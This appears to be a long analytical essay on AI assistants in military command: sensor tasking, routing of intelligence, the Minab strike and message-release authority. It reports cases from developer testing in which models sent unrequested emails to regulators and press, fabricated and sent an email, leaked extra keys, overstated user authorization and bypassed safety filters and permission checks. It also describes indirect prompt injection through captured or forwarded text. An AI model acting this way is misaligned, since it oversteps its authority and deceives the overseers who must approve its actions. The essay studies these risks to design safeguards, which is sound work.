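The choice changes twice although the enemy, the sensors and the arithmetic stay the same. Whoever sets the penalties strongly influences where the drone goes, and that person may be a contractor who wrote the default settings a year earlier. A staff would struggle to set a sensible penalty for alarming a foreign pilot, and might do better to forbid some radar uses outright than to give them a penalty that a valuable enough target could outweigh.

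The formula also gives some information a value of zero. A sensor that is right only 60% of the time adds nothing here, because north remains at least as good a choice as south after either report. A report that arrives after the company has moved and can't move back also adds nothing. The Army calls this deadline the "latest time information is of value". Some scheduling programs instead try to reduce uncertainty as much as possible. They would give the 60% sensor a small positive score and could send it out to learn something that no decision depends on.

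A language-model assistant may call a scheduling program of this kind as a tool, or it may write the tasking that seems to fit the request without calculating anything. The second method is easier to set up but harder to check, because it gives an officer no calculated figure, such as a cost of 2.5 points, to question. The model can write an explanation on request, but the explanation may not describe how it arrived at the tasking.

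### When drone hours follow past sightings

The calculation began with a 60% chance of the north crossing, a figure somebody has to supply. Software can estimate it from past sightings, but those also depend on where the sensors were pointed.

Suppose two districts, East and West, have the same amount of enemy traffic. In the first week, a drone spends equal time over each and sees 12 vehicles in East and 8 in West. The difference is luck, since with 20 sightings and equal traffic, a split at least that uneven happens about half the time.

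From then on, an assistant assigns drone hours in proportion to past sightings, so East gets 60% of the hours. Since an hour over either district is equally likely to turn up a vehicle, East also produces about 60% of the new sightings. The totals might reach 120 to 80 and later 1,200 to 800, each time seeming to confirm the first week. The split can shift while the totals are small, but each new sighting changes it less than the one before. It eventually stabilizes, and nothing in the process pulls it toward an even split.

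The mathematics comes from work on predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modeled the process as drawing colored balls from an urn. For the drone, the urn holds a red ball for each past sighting in East and a black ball for each in West. To decide where to fly, the program draws a ball and then puts it back. If the drone sees a vehicle, the program adds another ball of the same color.

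When the true rates are equal, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, whose shape depends only on the starting counts. With starting counts of 12 and 8, the average share is 60%, and East has about an 82% chance of permanently getting more than half the hours. More flying doesn't correct the imbalance, because the program never again compares the districts on equal terms.

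Ensign and colleagues proved that when the rates are unequal, the process eventually sends everyone to the area with the higher rate, even if a visit finds something 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other. Ignoring luck and starting from ten sightings in each area, the busier area would get 60% of the visits after roughly 1,400 sightings. Reaching ten visits for every one to the other area would take more than a trillion sightings, and no war would last long enough to produce that many. When two areas are this similar, the lasting effect of early luck is the more realistic worry for a military staff.

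Patrols can concentrate in one area faster when the areas differ more or when the program discards old data. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, deleting an average of 1% of the old records in each round. The busier area should have received about 57% of patrols, in proportion to its estimated drug use. When the program learned only from what patrols found, it ended up sending all of them there. A staff that discards stale sightings, as it usually should, would face some of the same risk.

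Independent reports help a good deal. In the policing model, these are residents' calls, which arrive whether or not a patrol is present. If they carry half the weight in the Oakland example, the busier area's share under the model's formula is about 60%, close to the correct 57%. This assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere. In a war, reports from villagers and ground patrols probably cluster where friendly troops already are, so they may correct less than they do in the model.

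Ensign and colleagues also propose a simple remedy that gives less weight to sightings from places that get more attention. If East receives 60% of the hours, the program keeps 40% of the sightings from East and 60% of those from West. The two districts then add records at the same rate, and the split drifts back toward half and half. Dividing each district's sightings by the hours flown over it has much the same effect. Either method needs some flights over both districts, since a district with no flights produces no sightings to adjust.

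The comparison with policing has limits. An enemy who notices the drone over East may move to West, whereas activity in the urn model does not move. Commanders may also have good reasons to concentrate on one district, such as a supply route that runs through it. Any competent intelligence officer knows to ask how long the drone was overhead, and an assistant can also correct for this if someone stores the flying hours beside the sightings and instructs it to use both.

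### Choosing the sources for a maritime picture

A program that follows past sightings at least has a rule that people can inspect, but a more capable assistant might decide for itself what information to collect next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that maintains the common operating picture for a group of warships. It combines surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and reports from allies. It also decides where the picture has gaps and queries the platforms it expects to fill them best.

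An assistant that tasks sensors judges where its own picture is incomplete. Suppose an aircraft last checked a northern strait at 2100 and found it empty. At midnight the assistant infers that the strait is still empty, sees no gap there and sends the aircraft south. The aircraft misses a submarine tender that enters the strait at 0100. The display shows no gap to alert the watch officer, because the assistant that failed to check the strait also decides which areas need checking.

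Richard and colleagues argue that choosing sources gives an assistant decision rights, meaning the power to settle a question, because the choice determines what information commanders can reason with. Human intelligence officers have always had the same influence, and under Army doctrine they also recommend collection and assess the results. But an operations officer normally commits the sensor, and can first ask why it should leave the strait. The maritime assistant recommends collection, commits the sensor and assesses the results many times an hour, without that exchange.

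In another of the paper's examples, the problem carries over to the next watch because the same assistant passes on its own inferences and real observations without distinguishing them. The officer who takes over at 0400 sees an empty strait and can't tell that it was last observed seven hours ago. A display that shows the time and source of the last observation would fix much of this. The staff could also reserve a few flights for places the assistant did not choose, to check how often the areas it calls "clear" really are clear.

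An assistant that chooses its own sources is also harder to test. If testers jam a radio link and the assistant responds by querying different ships, either the jamming or the change of ships could explain a worse picture. Richard and colleagues inferred these difficulties from how agents work and from documented test methods, and ran no experiments. The example shows how a failure could happen, but not how often it would or whether a tired human crew on watch would do better.

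### AI tasking in 2025 and 2026

Public accounts of systems in service describe activity close to sensor tasking, but none clearly describes sensor tasking itself. In the best-documented American case, Agent Network, agents search existing data for options to offer commanders. That search doesn't move a sensor, but the obvious next step for an agent that finds a gap in the data is to request a new observation, and a single tool could let it do so.

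Redirecting a drone would fall under the Pentagon's broader promise about commanders' decisions, but not its assurance about selecting and striking targets. The broader promise does not specify whether a person approves each flight or only a general rule in advance. The agents that European Command is developing raise the same question.

Palantir's 2023 demonstration shows a more cautious design, in which a person starts the search for a drone, but it gives little idea of how often a busy operator would reject the suggested drone. There is also little evidence from testing. Richard and colleagues collected 240 documented practices for testing military AI and other autonomous systems, but most of the relevant literature predates the use of agents.

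### Cueing inside a standing plan

An experienced intelligence officer might find these concerns excessive, because sensors routinely cue one another without a new command decision each time. The US Department of Defense's JP 2-01 describes a system that may automatically process and send out data from an intercepted electronic signal while cueing other platforms to collect more. Such a system is meant to be fast. If an officer had to approve every cue, a mobile missile launcher could be gone before the camera turned. Older Army guidance also supports the officer's view of authority, since it normally treats the commander's approval of the collection plan as granting the power to task.

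This reply is right when the approved plan has already settled the important choices. Suppose the plan says, "If the ground sensors on the north road detect tracked vehicles, turn the mast camera to the road for ten minutes." This specifies the trigger, the sensor, the place and the duration. The camera has no competing job, emits nothing and stays where it is. Software that turns the camera is carrying out the commander's decision, and it would make little difference whether a language model, a simple script or a corporal turned it.

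A plan might instead read "Use available sensors to resolve gaps in the picture." The commander may have signed both plans, but under this one the assistant decides what counts as a gap, which sensor to move and what to stop watching. Calling the result a cue doesn't make it routine. Many real plans will fall between the two, and a little more detail can make a large difference. For instance, a plan might let the drone leave the supply road for up to 20 minutes unless a convoy is using the road. This kind of advance permission is a standing authority, one of the tiers a staff can use to sort an assistant's actions.

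Plans also go out of date. A radar cue that was harmless on Monday, when the sea was empty, may be provocative on Thursday, when a foreign patrol aircraft is circling the ship. The trigger and the sensor are the same, so the software will proceed unless the plan includes a condition about who is nearby.

The trouble with East and West can arise even when the plan is precise and current, because each cue sends the drone to a place where something has already turned up. An officer who checks the cues one at a time will probably find nothing wrong. To notice the drift, the officer would need a weekly total of the hours flown over each district.

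## How routing intelligence decides who knows what

When the drone at the river reports fourteen tanks on the north road, someone has to decide who hears about it. A headquarters receives far more reports than its commander can read, so staff officers do most of the sorting. An assistant that takes over this work also decides much of what the commander knows. The command theorists Alberts and Hayes describe any command arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Richard and colleagues use this scheme to argue that AI agents change all three at once, often without anyone in the organization choosing the change.

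### How a report finds its reader

Commanders state in advance what they need to know, and US doctrine calls these the commander's critical information requirements. Some concern the enemy and the surroundings, such as "Which crossing will the enemy reserve use?" Others concern the commander's own force, such as "Tell me if the antitank company falls below eight working vehicles." A useful requirement helps the commander make a decision, as the question about the crossing does.

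The staff turns the requirements into routine procedures. A distribution list sets which offices receive each type of report. An alert interrupts someone when a report meets a set threshold (here, eight vehicles). Most other news goes into a periodic summary, perhaps half a page at 0600. A duty officer can also bypass the routine and walk a report across the tent if it fits no requirement but looks wrong.

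A language model suits this work because it can apply requirements written in ordinary language. It can connect "heavy engine noise near the quarry" with the question about the reserve, which a keyword filter would probably miss. But it also has to interpret vague requirements such as "anything unusual on the south road", where nearly all of the judgment about what counts as unusual is left to the model.

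Suppose three weaker reports about the south crossing arrive along with the drone's report. A villager heard tracked vehicles. A patrol heard engines and noticed a ramp cut into the riverbank. An allied liaison officer passed on word of vehicles in the same area. The assistant writes, "Enemy armor confirmed on north road. Unconfirmed reports of movement in south."

Both sentences are accurate, but the assistant made several decisions in writing them. It ranked the north first. It merged three reports into one phrase without indicating whether they were independent or all came from the same villager. If the staff starts at even odds and each source is right 80% of the time, two independent reports raise the probability of armor in the south to 94%. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%. The assistant also left out the ramp, because no requirement mentioned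 riverbanks. And it sent the brief to the commander but not to the antitank company, whose captain could have sent someone to look before the company went north.

Each further summary loses more information. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system in which agents at several levels of command exchange summaries in ordinary language. If each summary keeps the word "unconfirmed" four times out of five, the word remains after three summaries about half the time.

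### Setting an alert threshold

A threshold for how much a report matters is harder to set than one for working vehicles. Suppose 2,000 reports reach a headquarters during a 12-hour watch, and 20 of them are real warnings that someone should act on. The assistant scores every report from 0 to 100 and sends an alert for each one above a threshold. Routine reports average 40 and real warnings average 70, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The watch officer has time to check 100 alerts, at about seven minutes each, and takes them in no particular order.

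| Threshold | False alarms | Real warnings the officer reads | Real warnings buried among unread alerts | Real warnings that trigger no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 70 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 65 | 95 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| 60 | 181 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 55 | 314 | 5 | 12 | 3 |

A threshold of 55 is no better for the officer than one of 80. The assistant withholds most of the real warnings at 80, while at 55 it sends nearly all of them along with more than 300 false alarms. Even at 70, where the assistant flags only 2.3% of routine reports, more than four in five alerts are false because routine reports outnumber real warnings 99 to 1.

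Sorting the alerts by score would keep a low threshold from doing harm, because the officer would always read the top 100. But those 100 would still include only about 12 of the 20 warnings, and the officer would have no time for the rest of the inbox. A better model would help much more. If real warnings averaged 85 points instead of 70, the officer would see about 18 of the 20 with a threshold of 66.

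### Why omissions are hard to notice

Omissions in a brief are harder to catch than errors. If the brief puts the tanks on the wrong road, a drone operator who reads it can object. A brief that leaves out the ramp reads just as well as one that includes it. The patrol knows about the ramp but has no reason to think the commander doesn't. Anyone else would have to find the gap by going back to the original reports, which the assistant is meant to save them from reading.

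The difference also affects how staffs adjust their software. An officer who deals with 95 false alarms a night will ask for a higher threshold, but nobody will complain about the seven warnings that never appeared. The threshold may gradually rise over a few months, and each change will seem like an improvement.

Random checks can correct for this, but they take time. With the threshold at 65, about 7 real warnings lie among nearly 1,900 reports that triggered no alert. Someone who reads 100 of those reports at random has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one warning. Seven such checks would find at least one about 94% of the time. If reading a report takes as long as checking an alert, each sample takes one person a full watch, so a busy headquarters will be tempted to skip it.

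### Guesses that outlast the watch

An assistant with a memory also influences what the next shift knows. If it mixes its inferences with observations, as the maritime assistant did when it kept the strait marked as empty, those inferences can affect how it sorts new reports.

1. At 2210 radar picks up a slow contact. The assistant judges from its speed that it is probably a fishing boat, and stores "contact 7: fishing boat".
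2. The watch changes at midnight. At 0130 an aircraft reports an odd radio signal from the same position. With a fishing boat on file there, the assistant gives the report 45 points and sends no alert. If the note had read "slow contact, type unknown", the same report might have scored 75.
3. At 0400 a third watch takes over. The log now shows a fishing boat that has been there for almost six hours without an alert.

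Because of the guess, the evidence against it has gone unseen, and the guess now looks better supported than it did at the start. Human watches also pass on guesses as facts, but the outgoing officer can usually say who saw the boat. An assistant that stored only its conclusion has no record of the source to look up.

Ordinary safeguards may not catch the problem, because militaries typically retest software when someone declares a change, and here the version number stays the same while the stored notes grow. Richard and colleagues conclude that the test evidence can go out of date while the official records still list the system as unchanged. Freezing the memory would keep the system as tested but remove the continuity that made the assistant useful at handover. A less drastic remedy is to store inferences separately from observations and give each inference an expiry time. The software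 could also score every report again without the inferences and alert someone when the two scores differ widely. That would produce more false alarms, since most slow contacts are presumably fishing boats.

### When a report works as an instruction

A language model receives both instructions and reading material as text. The surrounding program can label one passage as the officer's request and another as a retrieved report. Developers train models to follow these labels, but the models don't always do so. A sentence inside a report can therefore steer the assistant as if an officer had typed it.

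This can happen by accident. If a forwarded message includes the line "Disregard earlier reports from this post", which another headquarters meant for its own staff, the assistant might start giving that post's reports low scores. Security researchers call the deliberate version indirect prompt injection. Military intelligence is an obvious target because much of what its staff reads (captured documents, intercepted messages, public posts) comes from people who may want to deceive it. An assistant might mistake a captured order to withdraw for an instruction to itself, whereas a clerk would know whom the order was for.

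When harmful text in incoming material affects routing, the likely result is that a report never reaches anyone, and this is the kind of failure a staff is least likely to notice. Richard and colleagues point out that checking the text's format or whether its values fall within an allowed range doesn't show that it is safe, since a harmful sentence can be perfectly well formed. A staff can limit the damage by restricting what the assistant may do while it handles outside material. The staff can also leave the distribution list to a simple program that never interprets the text.

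### The Minab school strike

The best-documented recent case of intelligence failing to guide a decision is the American strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one US missile hit the school. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, while a later Bloomberg investigation put the number of children killed at 123 or more.

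According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, the US had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool. Nobody had linked that tool to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Nobody updated the database entry, despite several reviews of the building. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

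Commanders did receive a more general warning. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report, that critical databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Common Dreams, summarizing CNN's reporting, mentions three sources who described messages to senior officials about the age of the intelligence.

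The 2019 note was about one building, while the warnings were about the age of the data. If most Iranian targets carried the same warning, it couldn't have helped a commander tell the school from a working naval base. The number of targets that carried it is not public.

People also restricted what others could learn after the strike. Cohen reports that Central Command, which ran the war, let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, even though commanders who were still launching strikes could have used that information to avoid mistakes. By early July nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. A US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

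Officials have given the press conflicting accounts of AI's part in the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably human. According to the same report, Anthropic's model Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* likewise relied on unnamed sources. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports these findings, but its headline overstates them, since AI was one factor among several and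 the Pentagon had published nothing.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the use of AI in the strike did not violate the company's "red lines", its limits on how customers may use its models, according to News Times' *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'* (2026). He also said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). Both companies have an obvious interest in avoiding blame, and a use of AI can stay within Anthropic's limits and still contribute to a mistake.

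The public record doesn't establish whether a language model proposed, ranked or summarized this target. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but those reports don't establish that the school was among them. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. The independent investigator submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), and does not appear to have released them by early December.

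### The case for automated routing

Supporters of automated routing can cite Minab too. The 2019 note went unused for almost seven years in a system built around manual entry. Semafor reports that public information showed a school at the site, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Software could compare each target with recent images and public maps and send any mismatch to an analyst. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for this. Human analysts are also scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that it was already hard to find people for targeting jobs in 2017. An assistant that misses 8 warnings out of 20 may still do better than an understaffed office working from old spreadsheets.

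The Army has reason to want faster routing, since a battalion that learns of the ramp at midnight can act on it, but by 0600 it may be too late. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*, reports that Army and industry speakers expect AI might help move intelligence up and down the echelons more quickly.

This case is strong for reports that get lost between systems but weaker for warnings that reach a commander in a hurry. If software checks 1,000 targets on the first day of a war and flags 5% of them, an analyst who spends ten minutes on each flag would need a little over eight hours to review them. If the records are so old that the software flags 30%, the review would take 50 hours, and a commander under pressure would have a much stronger reason to approve the flagged targets without checking them. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be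 enough when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Software can keep a record of every report it held back, with the score it gave, more reliably than a tired duty officer can. That record makes the random checks possible, provided someone has time to do them. A cautious staff could also let the assistant add readers to a report but never remove anyone from the standing distribution list. Nobody would lose a report they receive today, but their inboxes would be at least as full. Under that rule, an assistant with access to both systems could have forwarded the 2019 note to the people who maintained the target database.

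## Who drafts and who releases a military message

Forwarding the 2019 note about the school would have meant sending a message, and militaries have detailed rules on who may do that. The rules separate the person who writes a message from the person who authorizes it. An assistant that writes and sends a message in a few seconds can end up doing both jobs, sometimes without anyone on the staff intending it.

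### Originator, drafter and releaser

The three main roles come from *ACP 121 (G)*, a 2004 communications manual that the United States shares with its allies. The originator is the command, unit or headquarters on whose authority a message goes out. The drafter is the person who composes it. The releasing officer, or releaser, is the person who authorizes its transmission in the originator's name.

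Suppose a captain on a brigade staff writes "Bridge 14 closed to heavy vehicles" and the operations officer approves it. The brigade is the originator, the captain is the drafter and the operations officer is the releaser. One person can hold more than one role, as when a commanding officer both writes and releases a message.

Release authority is the delegated power to send a message or order in the commander's name. According to *The Message*, a chapter of a 1964 US Navy manual for radio operators, the commanding officer ordinarily releases messages but may delegate this authority. Under *Naval Messages and GENADMINs*, a current Marine Corps procedure, the commander designates releasers in writing, and different releasers handle different types and classifications of message.

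Under the allied manual, the releaser decides whether a message is necessary, checks its type and addressees, and makes sure it uses the right form and its text follows the drafting rules. The releaser also determines its security classification and its precedence (how urgently the network should handle it), signs it, and forwards it for transmission. In US Navy practice, the signature validates the contents as well as authorizing transmission.

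The operations officer who releases a message about a bridge is not expected to have inspected the bridge. The officer relies on the captain who drafted the message after speaking to the engineers. If an AI assistant drafted it, perhaps nobody on the staff spoke to the engineers, and the officer is taking responsibility for a report that only software has processed.

### From the paper form to the Release button

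For a paper message, the drafter fills in a form, the releaser signs it, and an operator in the communications center checks the signature and transmits the text. Under the 1964 manual, operators had to know who had releasing authority and check every message for a signature. The Marine Corps procedure involves more people. A senior administrator checks the format and a security manager checks the classification before the release authority signs. An account operator then submits the message, and a clerk files a copy.

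Current software does some of this work. Isode's *Draft, Review and Release*, a paper by a company that sells military messaging software, describes the process in its own product:

1. The drafter writes the message as if to its final recipients, and picks a releaser and any reviewers.
2. The software encloses the draft, addresses included, in a second message to the reviewer, who approves it or rejects it with comments.
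3. The releaser sees the enclosed draft and presses Release or sends it back.
4. The software takes the recipients from the draft, sends the message and notifies the drafter.

The system now stores who has the right to release a message, so operators no longer check signatures. According to Isode, the final sender still accepts formal responsibility on behalf of the organization, and legal responsibility if necessary.

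Many messages can skip the releaser. An administrator assigns rights to each role, such as "chief engineer", and whoever is on shift in that role uses them. A role may be allowed only to draft, to send anything directly, or to send directly under conditions, which can include a maximum priority and lists of permitted and forbidden subject codes. For example, a supply clerk might send routine messages about fuel directly, while anything urgent or about operations goes to a releaser.

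A staff could let an assistant release routine messages on certain subjects without human review. But whoever writes a message normally also fills in its priority and subject code, so the assistant would determine whether a person sees the message first. If it put an instruction to halt a convoy under "fuel status" at routine priority, the instruction would go out without review. A careless clerk could make the same mistake. A safer rule would depend on things the assistant can't set, such as a fixed template and a fixed list of addressees.

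### What a Navy training command lets its staff release

A 2025 instruction from the Naval Education and Training Command, which trains the US Navy's sailors, sorts messages by what they do. Staff may release routine messages as long as these don't direct action, change policy, or approve operations, plans or orders. Here is how the rule might apply to some invented messages:

| Message | Can staff release it? |
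|---|---|
| "Course 14 has three empty seats in March." | Yes |
| "Fill the three seats in Course 14 by Friday." | No, it directs action |
| "Students no longer need a swimming test before arrival." | No, it changes policy |
| "The plan for the March exercise is approved." | No, it approves a plan |
| "Course 14 meets in building 12 from Monday." | Arguable |

The message about building 12 is worded as news, but the schools will have to send their students somewhere else. Naval messages distinguish "action" addressees, who must deal with the contents, from "information" addressees, who only need to know them, but the 1964 manual similarly warned radio operators that information addressees very often have to do something within their own commands.

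In a training command, most such cases are harmless. A field headquarters has more of them, such as the notice about bridge 14, and they can have serious consequences. A headquarters that adopted the Navy's rule would probably need to add a question about what the recipients are likely to do.

The same instruction covers the signature machine, a device that reproduces the commander's signature. Staff may use it only on documents the commander has approved, so the decision to sign remains the commander's. The same rule can apply to an assistant. If the commander approves the exact text and addressees, an assistant that then sends the message is doing clerical work. But an assistant may also be able to change the text or add an addressee before sending, which a signature machine can't do.

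### Three ways to connect an assistant

An assistant that only drafts leaves the roles of drafter and releaser mostly intact. It has no tool for sending, so its text waits in a queue until an officer authorizes it. This arrangement best fits the label "decision support".

Using an AI assistant to draft a message can remove a reader from the process. When a captain drafts a message and a major releases it, two people have read it. If the major asks an assistant for the text and then releases it, only one person has. Under the allied definition, the drafter is a person, and a staff could use that definition to restore the second reader. The staff could name whoever requested the text as the drafter, require that officer to check it against its sources, and have someone else release anything important.

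A staff might also let the assistant release a defined class of routine messages, such as a fuel report to division at 0600 and 1800. The commander then gives standing authority for those messages, and most of the releaser's work happens once, when somebody writes the rule. The rule can set the form, addressee and precedence, but classification is harder to set in advance. Most fuel reports aren't sensitive, but one that shows a battalion drawing three times its normal fuel may reveal where tomorrow's attack will start.

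A necessary report can also suddenly become unnecessary. In an emergency, a commander can impose MINIMIZE, an order to cut message and telephone traffic drastically so that vital messages get through. A clerk who hears the order stops sending routine reports, but the assistant will keep sending them twice a day unless its rule has an exception for MINIMIZE.

Finally, an assistant may send messages through a chat program or software interface that has no release step, so the tool call itself releases the message. The closest equivalent to a releaser is the person who configured the assistant's permissions, perhaps months earlier, and who has never seen the message. A single permission setting could give an assistant more release authority than most captains have, although the Marine Corps wants that authority designated in writing.

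Civilian office software already lets users choose whether to approve each message an AI sends. Users can let Claude send, answer and forward Gmail messages without confirming each one, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents and hazards. The entry dates from August and mentions no actual incidents.

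### Messages nobody asked for

The missing release step matters more because models sometimes send messages nobody requested. The best evidence of this comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model.

An early case appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published in May 2025. In a simulated drug company, the model worked as an assistant with access to files and email. A simulated user asked it a simple question that had little to do with fraud, but the model came across evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators. Before the user could step in, it emailed a report and an offer of testimony to two federal offices, copying the securities regulator's whistleblower address and a news organization.

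The setup encouraged this, since the model had standing instructions to act boldly in service of its values and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. No headquarters is likely to write such instructions. But Anthropic also lists "take initiative" among the phrases that led to very bold actions when users were doing something egregiously wrong. Armies prize initiative in junior officers, and a staff could easily put that phrase in an assistant's instructions without expecting that result.

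Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 cases (14%) for Claude Opus 4 and between 36 and 45 for three other Claude models. Many of the conversations were attempts to provoke bad behavior, so the 14% rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary office use. The count covers all kinds of actions, not just emails.

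An AI assistant can add material that nobody asked for to a message that somebody did request. In a sabotage test, researchers instructed Claude Opus 4 to leak one access key while it scheduled meetings. The model put that key in a meeting reminder, along with four other keys that nobody had mentioned. A log that records only whether somebody requested each email would not have shown the four extra keys.

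The tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic reported in February 2026 are closer to staff work. Researchers gave the model deliberately impossible computer tasks. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, the model sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. Unlike earlier models, it took unapproved shortcuts of this general kind even when its instructions discouraged them. NDTV, covering a separate Anthropic risk report that month, described unauthorized emails as rare.

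An officer might ask the assistant to forward the engineers' report on bridge 14, not knowing that the engineers haven't filed it yet. If the assistant writes a plausible report itself and sends it to the convoy planners, the log will contain a request and a matching message. Nothing will look wrong, and the officer may not find out until the real report arrives.

Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 leaked confidential material to regulators or the press at a "low but persistent rate" in simulations. In every case, a large organization was deliberately concealing serious harm, such as the contamination of a public water supply. The company advised against giving such models powerful tools where they may see what a reasonable person could take for evidence of grave institutional wrongdoing. A wartime headquarters could easily be such a place, because its files include reports of civilian deaths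 that investigators are still checking. A model on a classified network presumably couldn't email a newspaper, but it might be able to email another command.

The September 2026 evidence comes from real use inside Anthropic. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. It was trying to finish the user's task in all of these cases, which together made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

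These cases are relevant to message release because a release step in software is a permission check, although none of them is described as an email. The rate is low, but if 500,000 people in a large organization each drew 20 outputs a day from such a model, 0.01% would be 1,000 cases a day. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than previously released models, so a clearly written release rule may work better than it would have a year ago.

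Outside the laboratories, the evidence is thinner. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), another AI-generated entry, describes a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology that sent emails without consent during private testing in San Francisco and kept reading inboxes after users revoked its access. If that account is right, a staff should withdraw an assistant's release authority at the mail server, where the assistant's own software can't get around it.

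Nearly all of the detailed evidence comes from one developer testing its own models, and none of it comes from a command post, so it doesn't show how often a military assistant would send something nobody requested. Even so, it makes it hard to dismiss the releaser as a formality left over from paper messages.

### When there is a releaser and it doesn't help

A releaser would catch many of these messages, but a staff can follow the procedure and still lose most of its value, most simply by releasing messages in bulk. Suppose an assistant prepares 40 messages for a brigade's move and offers the operations officer one button marked "Release all". By pressing it, the officer formally judges the necessity, addressees and precedence of all 40. The allied manual warns against letting signed messages pile up until the end of the day, because that burdens the communications staff, but with an assistant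 the messages pile up before they are signed. If 36 of them differ only in the unit and the start time, better software could list those in a table, so that the officer could check them together and spend more time on the other four.

Assistants also make it easy to address too many people, since adding a name takes them no effort. The manual instructs originators to address only those who must act or for whom the information is essential, and it keeps most messages within the originator's own chain of command. According to the manual, too many addressees can overload the network, but the overload now falls mainly on the people who read the messages.

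Text can change between approval and transmission. In Isode's system, a drafter can send a draft to several reviewers at once, revise it, and attach their responses to the version that goes to the releaser. For example, an engineer might approve a version that uses the southern ford, and the releaser might then receive one that uses the northern ford but is still marked "approved". Software can prevent this by computing a short digital fingerprint of the text and addresses at each approval and cancelling the approval if the fingerprint changes. A fingerprint doesn't cover material outside the message. If the message reads "follow the route on the shared map" and an assistant later edits the map, the order changes but the fingerprint still matches.

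When agents write to each other, there may be no message in the formal sense. For example, a brigade's supply agent asks the division's transport agent for ten trucks, and the transport agent reserves them. The brigade is presumably the originator, but no person drafted or released anything, and another brigade may now be short of trucks. A releaser's signature lets the recipient rely on a claim that a message was approved. If the supply agent's request includes the words "approved by the operations officer", the transport agent may have only those words as evidence of approval.

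According to Anthropic's September findings, Mythos 5.1 sometimes overstated what its user had authorized, and it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5, another of the company's models. In this case, one such agent could make a false claim of authorization and another could accept it. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated behavioral tests have relatively thin coverage of settings with several agents. Before it reserves a truck, the receiving software could check for a digital signature that only the operations officer can produce, which would be more reliable than the wording of a request.

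The distinction between drafting and releasing a message is weakest in chat. Suppose an assistant posts "Recommend all vehicles clear Route Blue by 0300" in the operations channel under the headquarters' name, and a tired lieutenant reads it as an order and moves six trucks. The Army defines an order broadly enough to make that reading understandable. Nobody released the message, because the chat program has no release step, but it had the same effect as a released order. The assistant should at least post under its own name, and a staff could bar it from channels where orders normally appear. Labeling every post "not an order" would help only briefly, until people stopped noticing the label.

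### The cost of approving everything

One response is to require a human releaser for every message an assistant writes. Many staff officers would object that releasers would approve messages without reading them. If a brigade's assistant drafts 400 messages a day and each takes three minutes to read carefully, reading them all would take 20 hours. A single officer on a 12-hour shift couldn't do it even with no other duties, and would start releasing messages unread. Such approvals may be worse than none, because recipients and later investigators will assume that somebody checked. Isode's message format lets a reviewer, but not the releaser, return a draft as "not reviewed", which counts as no objection but not as approval.

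The objection is much weaker if only some messages need a releaser. If 60 of the 400 messages tell someone to act, go outside the command or depart from a template, reading those takes three hours. The other 340 can go out directly. The assistant shouldn't decide alone which messages need a releaser, for the same reason it shouldn't choose its own subject codes.

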